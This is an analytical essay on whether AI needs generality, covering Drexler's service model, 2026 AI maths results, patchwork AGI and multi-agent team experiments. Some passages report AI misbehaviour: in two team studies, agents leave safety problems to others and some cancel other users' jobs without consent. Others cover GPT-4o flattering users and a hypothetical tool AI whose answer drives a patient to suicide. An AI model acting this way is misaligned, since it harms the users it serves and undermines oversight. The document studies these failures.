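A clear score helps a specialist because developers can train directly towards it. They can check a storm forecast against the storm's actual path, and a prediction about a protein against laboratory measurements. But clear scores can't fully explain why specialists do better, because mathematics also has them and general models caught up there. Developers can train general models on checkable problems too. Where people disagree about what makes a good answer, as with advice to doctors, which model scores better may depend on who chose the questions and the graders.

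Fixed inputs and outputs also favour specialists. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a classifier that sorts patients' requests according to one hospital's rules. With only 0.1 billion weights, it beat both a medical language model and a general model with 7 billion weights. The comparison was uneven because only the small classifier had trained on the hospital's data. Still, this job requires knowledge of the hospital's own categories much more than broad knowledge of drugs. A doctor with an unusual patient can't reduce the problem to such fixed inputs and outputs.

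A specialist that is faster or cheaper to run can be the better choice even when a general model is equally accurate. The hurricane model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a specialised chip, so forecasters can now look at 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm, up from 50 the year before. A hospital that sorts thousands of messages a day has a similar reason to prefer the small classifier. For a job that comes up twice a year, a specialist may never save enough to cover the expense of collecting data and training it, in which case a slightly less accurate general model is the better choice.

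## The case that open-ended problems need generality

Some problems, unlike storm forecasting, are open-ended, meaning that nobody can specify the steps, and sometimes even the measure of success, in advance. Examples include running a company and much scientific research. People who favour general AI argue that specialist training can't prepare a system for such problems, because nobody knows what to train it on.

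### Two ways to become good at a task

This argument draws on a distinction that the AI researcher Richard Ngo made in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can handle a new task with little or no training on it, because it uses what it learned from other tasks. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a very general technology for which people still had to design a separate device for each use. The early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 were examples of generalisation, because they could answer questions and summarise articles without separate training for each task.

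The distinction concerns how a system acquired its abilities, so it doesn't quite match the one between narrow and general systems. A developer could train one system on a thousand tasks in turn, which would give it a wide range without much generalisation. There is also no sharp line between the two approaches. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that there is a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. A system that has to memorise more and more patterns eventually needs to understand them at a more abstract level.

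### Running a company

Ngo gives chief executive as an example of a job poorly suited to the task-based approach. There are few cases to train on, feedback takes years, and conditions keep changing.

A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one. There are only thousands of large companies, and nobody can reset one to try a different strategy. Luck increases the amount of data needed. Suppose a policy adds 2 percentage points to a company's yearly growth, while luck typically moves growth by 20 points in either direction. After $n$ years, the average is uncertain by about $20/\sqrt{n}$ points, so it takes 400 years to reduce the uncertainty to 1 point, half the size of the effect. A developer could get the same precision by pooling one year's results from 400 companies, but only if the policy works equally well for airlines and bakeries and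 no recession hits them all at once.

Slow feedback limits learning even if the lessons are clear. A new factory may take five years to pay off. A chief executive who makes one such investment at the start of every year will have seen the results of only six after ten years. By then interest rates, rivals and laws will have changed, and some lessons will be out of date. Developers could let a system practise in a simulated economy, but the simulation would contain only the surprises that somebody had thought to include.

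People run companies mostly with skills they picked up elsewhere, such as in school, more junior jobs and arguments with colleagues. Ngo expects an AI system would have to do the same.

### From open-endedness to breadth

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Some important problems cannot be specified or practised in advance.
2. Competence at them must come from skills learned elsewhere.
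3. Nobody can tell beforehand which skills a problem will need.
4. A system for such problems must therefore be broad.

The claim that we can't know which skills will be needed is too strong if taken literally. A chief executive will certainly need arithmetic and some law, and will almost certainly never need to identify beetles. So the argument supports a wide range of abilities, but not an unlimited one. That range probably includes persuasion and long-range planning, which weakens the safety case for stopping short of full generality.

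### Dividing the problem into bounded parts

People usually break an open-ended problem into parts. A retailer can use one system to forecast demand, another to set prices and a third to plan deliveries, and developers can train each on plenty of past cases. Many parts of an open-ended problem can therefore be practised, which is a good answer to the claim that such problems can't be.

But someone has to choose the parts and notice when they no longer fit the problem. A video rental chain in 2005 could have had excellent systems for stocking films, choosing shop sites and predicting late returns. None of them would have warned the owners that customers would soon stop going to shops for films. Choosing the parts is an open-ended problem, with few past cases and slow feedback, so dividing the work moves the need for breadth to whoever divides it.

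### Letting human experts supply the breadth

One reply accepts that open-ended problems need broad knowledge but denies that the AI system has to have it. On this view, the people in charge need that knowledge, and their tools can stay narrow. Forecasters and officials already work this way with storm models.

Task-specific AI works well when experts know which field to turn to. A geometry problem shows what can happen when they don't. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a plane. A row of points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

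In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, whose richer symmetries produce more unit distances.

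Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well, and many geometers had thought about the problem, but for years no one combined their knowledge in the right way. The connection greatly surprised mathematicians, which is also the best evidence that people can't tell in advance which skills a problem will need. Human experts might have found it eventually, but relying on them for breadth can mean a long wait, which matters more for a disease than for a geometry problem about points.

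### Learning quickly instead of knowing widely

A system might also start with little knowledge and learn whatever each new problem requires. This is close to Goldfeder and colleagues' idea of superhuman adaptable intelligence. If a system can study company law on the day a lawsuit arrives, it may not matter that nobody foresaw the lawsuit.

A fast learner still needs something to learn from, though. Learning faster would not have given the chief executive more than six results in ten years. The system could read about other companies, but then its competence would again come from outside the job, as Ngo's argument requires. It would also need enough language to follow a law textbook and enough general knowledge to recognise that the problem was a legal one. Speed of learning depends heavily on prior knowledge, and the systems that now pick up new tasks most easily are foundation models,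 which have already been trained on a wide range of material.

So the proposal redefines generality more than it abandons it. Such a learner would be highly general from its first day by Chollet's definition, but would score poorly on Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist until it had studied for a while.

The difference matters a good deal for safety because a storm model that can't break into computers today won't be able to next week, but a system that can quickly learn anything might. Its developers would have to control what it studies, and that control could fail like any other limit on what a system is permitted to do. They could instead keep the learner in the laboratory and release only the specialists it produces, which would no longer learn. That would restore much of the safety of narrow systems for ordinary products, but such specialists are poorly suited to a problem that keeps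 changing.

### The mathematics of 2026

Research mathematics partly tests whether open-ended problems need generality. The question is usually precise, but nobody knows which steps will lead to an answer, and nobody can practise on a solution that hasn't been found. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps doing so. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it does not. Under a smooth outside force, a vortex can spiral inward and stretch until its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents worked at once to find the proof, and they finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. According to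 Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI's researchers steered the agents a good deal. They chose the problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the solution to the easier problem to work from. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups, including the one that went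 on to succeed.

Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. In its announcement, OpenAI said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it did not rule this out.

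The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which many variables each take one of $k$ values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, finding a solution is easy, because you can guess one variable's value and follow the links. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to fail. Specifically, for a large enough $k$, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can. A fast method for doing this would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that are thought to have none. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, among 372 groups of results.

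In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$ is $ad - bc$, and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, the permanent adds all the products, including those the determinant subtracts. The determinant of an $n$-by-$n$ table can be computed with fewer operations than some fixed power of $n$, and the new proofs show that the permanent cannot. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof implies that the number of operations for the permanent grows at least as fast as $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant $c$, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power $n^k$ equals $e^{k\log n}$, so both bounds eventually exceed it however large $k$ is. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*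 that the releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

### What the models had and what people did

The table compares four of these results. The details of Anthropic's proof come from Faisal (2026), *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. The other details come mainly from OpenAI's own pages, including *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

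| Result | Model | Tools and computing power | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | A "general-purpose reasoning model" not trained specifically for mathematics | No added machinery for searching through proof strategies | Chose a collection of Erdős's problems; outside mathematicians checked the proof |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | An unreleased model, still in training | About 10,000 agents, a saved copy of the internet, the ability to run code | Chose problems, wrote prompts, moved agents, shared ideas between groups |
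| Unique Games (October) | An unreleased "frontier model" | For the average result in the release, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking | Chose the problems |
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic's proof (November) | An internal research version of Claude | About 73,000 lines of computer-checkable proof, which the model wrote | Helped to improve the presentation |

Only the model behind the May result is explicitly described as general-purpose. OpenAI says that the Navier–Stokes model set records on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", which implies that the model does other things too. OpenAI does not describe how it trained the model. Claude models are generally foundation models, though a research version may have had extra training in mathematics. Both laboratories have probably trained their models extensively on problems with checkable answers.

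The results do show wide range within mathematics. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that the Navier–Stokes model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of the subject. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems by October, so the 372 groups of results are roughly one for every eleven problems. No solutions existed for the model to practise on, so it must have used skills it had learned on other problems.

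It is unclear whether the system needed any knowledge from outside mathematics. A system trained on every branch of mathematics and nothing else would also have known the number theory behind the May result. To find out, a laboratory would have to train such a system with similar computing power and give it the same problems. Until then, the results are good evidence that breadth across a whole discipline helps solve hard problems, but weak evidence that knowing about medicine and poetry also helps. A mathematics-only system would still be too broad to provide many of the safety gains people expect from narrowness, since the same release covered a lot of theoretical computer science.

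The results are also mixed evidence on whether people need to divide up a problem. For Navier–Stokes, people chose which questions to pursue and which partial results to pass on. But most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so people only had to supply the question.

### Why a proof checker matters

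A computer can check mathematical proofs written in Lean, the language AlphaProof used, but most open-ended problems lack this advantage. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but they don't have to follow the argument.

In October they often couldn't. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), which reports these comments, adds that humans had apparently understood almost none of the October proofs yet. The checker had nevertheless confirmed the one Moshkovitz tried to read. Such checking matters even within mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes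 OpenAI's own warning that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues".

A checker also makes it worthwhile to try an enormous number of times. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

A system that is nearly always wrong can therefore solve the problem if something reliably picks out the attempt that worked. Suppose 10,000 agents wrote plans for a struggling airline instead. A few of the plans might be excellent, but the directors could tell whether a plan was good only by trying it and waiting several years. The agents would need good judgement in the first place, which they can't learn from a proof checker.

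Even people who expect general AI to be extremely powerful have treated mathematics as a special case. In the exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with the idea that a system might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends. He was much less comfortable with a system that designs molecular machines to be made in factories built from proteins, and called these "different orders of problem". The Riemann proof arrived in November, when Alpöge produced it with Anthropic's models in 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the proof is rather weak evidence about whether the same models could do open-ended engineering.

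### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis had proposed a harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have to work out what a better theory of gravity should look like, whereas a mathematician's open problem comes with a precise statement to prove.

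Many of the ideas behind general relativity existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that, within a small enough region, gravity can't be told apart from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, so the system could have checked its answer against one measurement. The theory's most famous prediction, that the Sun bends starlight, wasn't tested until an eclipse in 1919.

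The history also supports leaving breadth to human experts. Einstein did not know the geometry he needed, so in 1912 he asked a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help. Two specialists covered both fields by talking to each other, though it took Einstein to see that the physics needed geometry.

A pass would be impressive evidence that a system can invent something new, but weaker evidence of breadth, since a system that knew only physics and mathematics might manage it. A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1912 than developers now use to train a large model, so the system might fail for lack of data. Developers would also have to keep later knowledge out of the training data, including modern footnotes to old papers.

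The wording of the prompt could determine the result. A prompt that asks for a theory in which matter curves space and time already contains the central idea. A stricter test would give the system the literature of 1911 and ask it which problem in physics was most worth solving.

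## Many narrow services in place of one general agent

A router that passes requests to a thousand fixed specialists fails when a request fits none of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed solving this by including services that build new services. He called the resulting collection Comprehensive AI Services and argued that it could do everything people want from AGI without anyone building a single agent that does it all.

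### From bounded tasks to general ability

In this proposal, a service is an AI system that delivers a defined result with limited time and resources. In translation, one of Drexler's main examples, the system receives a text, and its job ends when it returns the translation. The system may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to get a difficult passage right, but the job doesn't reward it for acquiring money or planning for next year. If developers train it for efficiency as well as quality, the training penalizes any computation it spends on something other than translating.

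A service therefore has a bounded task, but it isn't necessarily narrow. Drexler thinks a system can safely have even vast knowledge of the world if its task stays bounded.

AI research consists of tasks such as choosing training data, designing networks, testing them and fixing what went wrong. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too, and automating each one speeds up work on the rest. In his account, the research process improves, while each product stays fixed until its developers replace it. Older accounts of runaway progress featured a single agent that kept rewriting itself.

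Automated research can supply new services on demand. Suppose a shipping company wants to predict which containers customs officers will hold, and no existing service does this. One service works out what the company wants, another chooses a network design and training data, and others test the result and monitor it in use. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a request falls in a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service trains a new service to fill it. The collection is general because it can extend itself. Drexler writes that the "C" in his acronym CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

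Drexler expected this arrangement to be safer than one general agent. Developers could test each part separately, limit the information it receives and have rival services criticise one another's proposals. But he warned that the same services could help people build dangerous agents or do deliberate harm, and that connected services might begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it.

Drexler returned to the subject after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He thought his model still described AI development well, but the technology had turned out very differently from what he had anticipated. He had imagined a separate system for each specialised service. Instead, a single general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers specialised it through prompts and fine-tuning. Drexler concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He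 also conceded that language models had weakened, though not destroyed, his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services.

### Developing a vaccine with services

Suppose a health agency wants a vaccine against a newly discovered virus. It could use four services:

- A literature service reads research on related viruses and returns a ranked list of viral proteins that the immune system might recognise.
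- A design service takes one of these proteins and returns a few versions that should be stable and provoke a strong response.
- A trial-planning service takes the laboratory results and returns doses, numbers of volunteers and rules for stopping early.
- A manufacturing service takes the chosen design and returns a production process with costs and a schedule.

People do the laboratory work, run the trial and operate the factory. Each service stops once it has delivered its result. The design service could be almost as narrow as AlphaFold, but the literature service probably could not, because reading research papers requires a broad command of language.

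Suppose the best design works well in animals but must be kept at −70°C, and the countries with the worst outbreaks have few freezers that cold. The agency could buy freezers, accept a weaker vaccine that survives in an ordinary refrigerator, or go back to the literature for another protein. Even if all four services have done their own jobs perfectly, none of them is tasked with making this decision.

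Someone or something has to do the overall planning. A fixed script could do it if every vaccine went through the same steps, but its programmer would have had to think of freezers in advance. A human director could do it, as directors do now, and the AI systems could then stay fairly narrow. Or the agency could use a planning service. To weigh the need for freezers against a weaker immune response, that service would need some knowledge of immunology, logistics, regulation and politics, so it would have to be a general system. It would not have to be autonomous, since it could give the director several options to choose from, with their estimated costs and risks.

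Drexler would divide the planning as well. One service could estimate the cost of the freezers and another could forecast deaths under each option. But as with the video rental chain, dividing the work still leaves a need for breadth, in this case to notice that freezers matter. The vaccine example therefore supports Drexler's claim that people can do without a general *agent*, but it gives much less reason to think they can do without general systems.

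Some research software already works this way. *The Denario project* (2025) describes a scientific research system with separate modules for jobs such as generating ideas and analysing data. Most of its agents perform their narrow roles by calling a general language model, such as GPT-5, Gemini or Claude, with a very specialised prompt.

### The cost of chaining

Suppose a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the job. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

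$$P = p^n$$

If each step in a ten-step chain succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A hundred-step chain at 99% per step succeeds only 37% of the time, and it would need about 99.9% per step to reach 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to a single general agent that works through the ten steps, so the length of a job is no reason in itself to prefer one agent. But the agent may be better at recovering from a mistake. If it made an error in step two, it may detect this at step seven and go back. A service that does only step seven receives the previous service's output, which may not reveal the error. Handovers can also lose information. The design service's analysis might give good reason to doubt its second-best protein, but that reason won't reach the trial planner if the output format has no place for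 it.

Checking can recover much of the loss. Suppose a checker catches 80% of bad results, never rejects a good one, and sends each bad result back for one more attempt at the same 95% success rate. Each step then succeeds with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \approx 0.988$$

and ten in a row succeed about 89% of the time. How well this works depends on the step. A laboratory can quickly discover that a protein is unstable, but a badly chosen measure of success in a trial may not come to light until the trial is over. The checker also has to make different mistakes from the service it checks. Drexler considers diversity among AI systems essential for this reason, and ten services built on the same foundation model may not provide it.

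### Objections from Ngo and Soares

Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler before it was published. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) summed up his objections by arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He later argued that competence at open-ended jobs has to come from learning other tasks.

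Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide cleanly. To write his critique, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the critique. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient.

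Drexler can reply that services can share components without becoming one agent, and that any mechanism that coordinates skills inside an agent could also coordinate separate services. Many skills, such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek, also contribute little to each other.

Foundation models have largely confirmed Ngo's point about shared faculties, but their success does not show that every job needs the whole network. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most agent products use only a small part of a general model's abilities, so a small model fine-tuned for the same prompts would be good enough. The paper acknowledges the counterargument that a large model's better understanding of language and the world may help even with narrow tasks. A small model can probably copy figures from an invoice, but it is much less likely to be able to write Ngo's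 critique.

Companies might also combine separate services. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on the advice of one AI service or on the way another carries it out. The company then has little reason to keep the executive, and may join the services into one system with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. A service that directs all the others for months would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, and if it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them.

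Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was blunter in 2022. He wrote that either the separate services fail to capture the heart of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough AGI to bring back the whole alignment problem. This seems too stark, since AlphaFold is important to biology and poses hardly any alignment problem. The objection is stronger against a planning service, which needs much of the breadth that makes general systems hard to align.

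Drexler's best reply is that joined services would still be easier to supervise than one opaque agent. People could read the plans passed between them, test the planner separately and keep strategic decisions for themselves. That is a good reason to keep the parts distinct, but companies may not do so. Foundation models have made services easy to join, and a short program can turn a question-answering model into an agent by giving it tools and feeding the results back to it. In his later update, Drexler accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

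The remaining objection is that general learners may arrive before a full set of services. Drexler expected advanced services to come first and to help people control any AGI agents that followed. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to that order, because a deep learning system trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well without learning to reason in general. But he thought a system that learned new tasks as fast as people do would make separate services unnecessary, and he expected unified agents to overtake them eventually. Soares expects general systems to advance rapidly before people with narrow tools can prevent a disaster.

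Foundation models acquired broad skills before anyone had built a comprehensive set of services, and developers then built many services from them. The critics therefore seem closer to the truth about the order of events, although today's models are far from the runaway system Soares fears. Drexler's separation between development and use has held up better. Companies generally train a model, test it and release it with fixed weights, so it does not retrain itself during use.

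### Patchwork AGI

Drexler described services that people would develop on purpose. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that something similar could form without anyone planning it. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which draws on Drexler's work, is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of AGI.

They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for company filings and market news. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that, in the example, none of the four could have produced alone.

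Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to encourage such networks. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper specialists and then need software to route work among them. Common standards for communication make it easier to add more agents. General ability might accumulate slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better way to divide up tasks. The network might not need a central coordinator, since agents could buy skills from one another. People could also work in the network, doing physical work or narrow expert tasks while the AI agents set the objectives.

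Such a network would have no release date and no single developer to test it, so people might not notice that it had become general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. They also propose markets in which agents trade with one another while cut off from the open internet and real financial systems. People would check the agents' outputs before these affected the outside world. If they are right, a rule that confines every AI system to one domain would not be enough to prevent general AI, because it would not cover combinations of systems.

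The hypothesis is still speculative, and the financial example is weaker than it looks because the four agents differ mainly in their tools. One general model with a search engine and the ability to run code could do all four jobs. The paper also starts from the observation that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities in 2025. Single models have improved a great deal since then, which makes it less likely that a patchwork will reach that range first. A patchwork may still be cheaper for everyday work.

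Whether a patchwork of narrow services counts as AGI depends partly on the definition. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would be genuinely intelligent, because human intelligence may also consist mostly of brittle expertise in particular domains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that many AGI agents could together form a superintelligence, much as people form organisations that can do more than any member. Those agents would already be general, so this approach would still require building general systems.

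### Two experiments with teams of agents

Two studies from late 2026 compared teams of AI agents with single agents. All the agents ran on general models, so neither study tested narrow services. But the studies show what can go wrong when several agents share a job, even if each can do its part.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

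No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445 \text{ dollars}$$

The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always do worse in teams. The second task was to build a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

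Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover harm, and to try to fix the harm they discovered. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. They explained much less of the gap on the news task.

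Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. A similar combination worked best when the researchers had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. In the vaccine example, this would mean giving someone the job of noticing the freezers. Whoever has that job needs to understand the whole project, so the remedy restores some of the breadth that dividing the work removed.

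*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people but share a resource. It compares teams of agents, one per user, against a single coordinator that serves everyone, using Claude, GPT and Qwen models in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the agents in a team could message each other.

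| Shared resource | Measure of success | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding four users' code changes before a release | Value of changes added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

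In the fourth setting, which involved group food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, the agent responsible for ordering had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it placed the order.

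Some simple fixes worked well. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 group orders, and when they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with about 46% without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, well above the coordinator's. So dividing work among agents doesn't have to make the result worse, but a fix for one setting may fail in another. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, but allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference to the group orders.

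These agents served users with competing wishes, so the study is closer to Tomašev and colleagues' market than to the vaccine project, where every service works for the same agency. Paliskara and colleagues also cite mixed results for agents with a shared goal. Teams of agents have improved scores on standard benchmarks, but a single agent often matches a team of identical ones, and coordination has reduced accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order.

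Narrow services would avoid some of these failures. A storm model would never cancel a colleague's job or invent an excuse for ignoring a problem, but it could not follow a new written instruction about urgent patients or manage a whole project. A set of these services would have to rely on fixed software rules, like the block on unread messages, and on a person or a general system that can recognize when the rules no longer fit.

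## Limiting what a general system may do

Even if a project needs a planner with broad knowledge, its owners can limit what the planner does. It could compare plans and, unlike a bounded service, answer questions on any subject. People, or simple software that people have checked, would take every action. This keeps the breadth that open-ended problems seem to need and reduces autonomy, which Aguirre treats as a separate property.

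### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave the best-known early version of this idea. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals that are good for people. Karnofsky thought switching on such an AI would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 experts had checked the argument for its safety, because nobody could have tested the theory by experiment.

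Karnofsky preferred something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action does best on some measure, such as arrival time. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, so an AGI could also run as a tool, with no goal of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone.

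Karnofsky also answered some likely objections. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it, and one that improves its own design can stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Someone who builds an agent to seize power would probably ignore theories of safe goals, so security is the remedy for that threat.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky granted that tool AI might be the best design but denied that it was simple or obviously safe. Unlike a driver judging a route, a doctor can't look at a DNA sequence and see that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. Developers might respond by having the system look for plans that people will understand, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader.

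Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without waiting for a person's approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a factory robot moves without first suggesting the movement to a worker.

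People don't always need to understand an answer to check it. If the answer is a protein, for example, a laboratory can make it and test it. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for open-ended problems, such as rescuing an airline, where no quick test exists.

Foundation models have since provided some support for each side. They acquired broad knowledge by predicting text, without being given a goal in the outside world, much as Karnofsky hoped. Developers then trained them further to give answers people liked, which selects words for their effect on the reader. GPT-4o, which was trained this way, flattered users to an extreme degree.

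### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI into four types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The examples here, about a city's water supply, are only illustrations.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Tells engineers where the next leak is likely |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | Repairs the leak that engineers point out, then stops |
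| Sovereign | Acts at its own discretion towards broad, long-term aims | Runs the water supply for decades as it judges best |
| Tool | Does its job without any design for pursuing goals | Calculates the pressure in each pipe |

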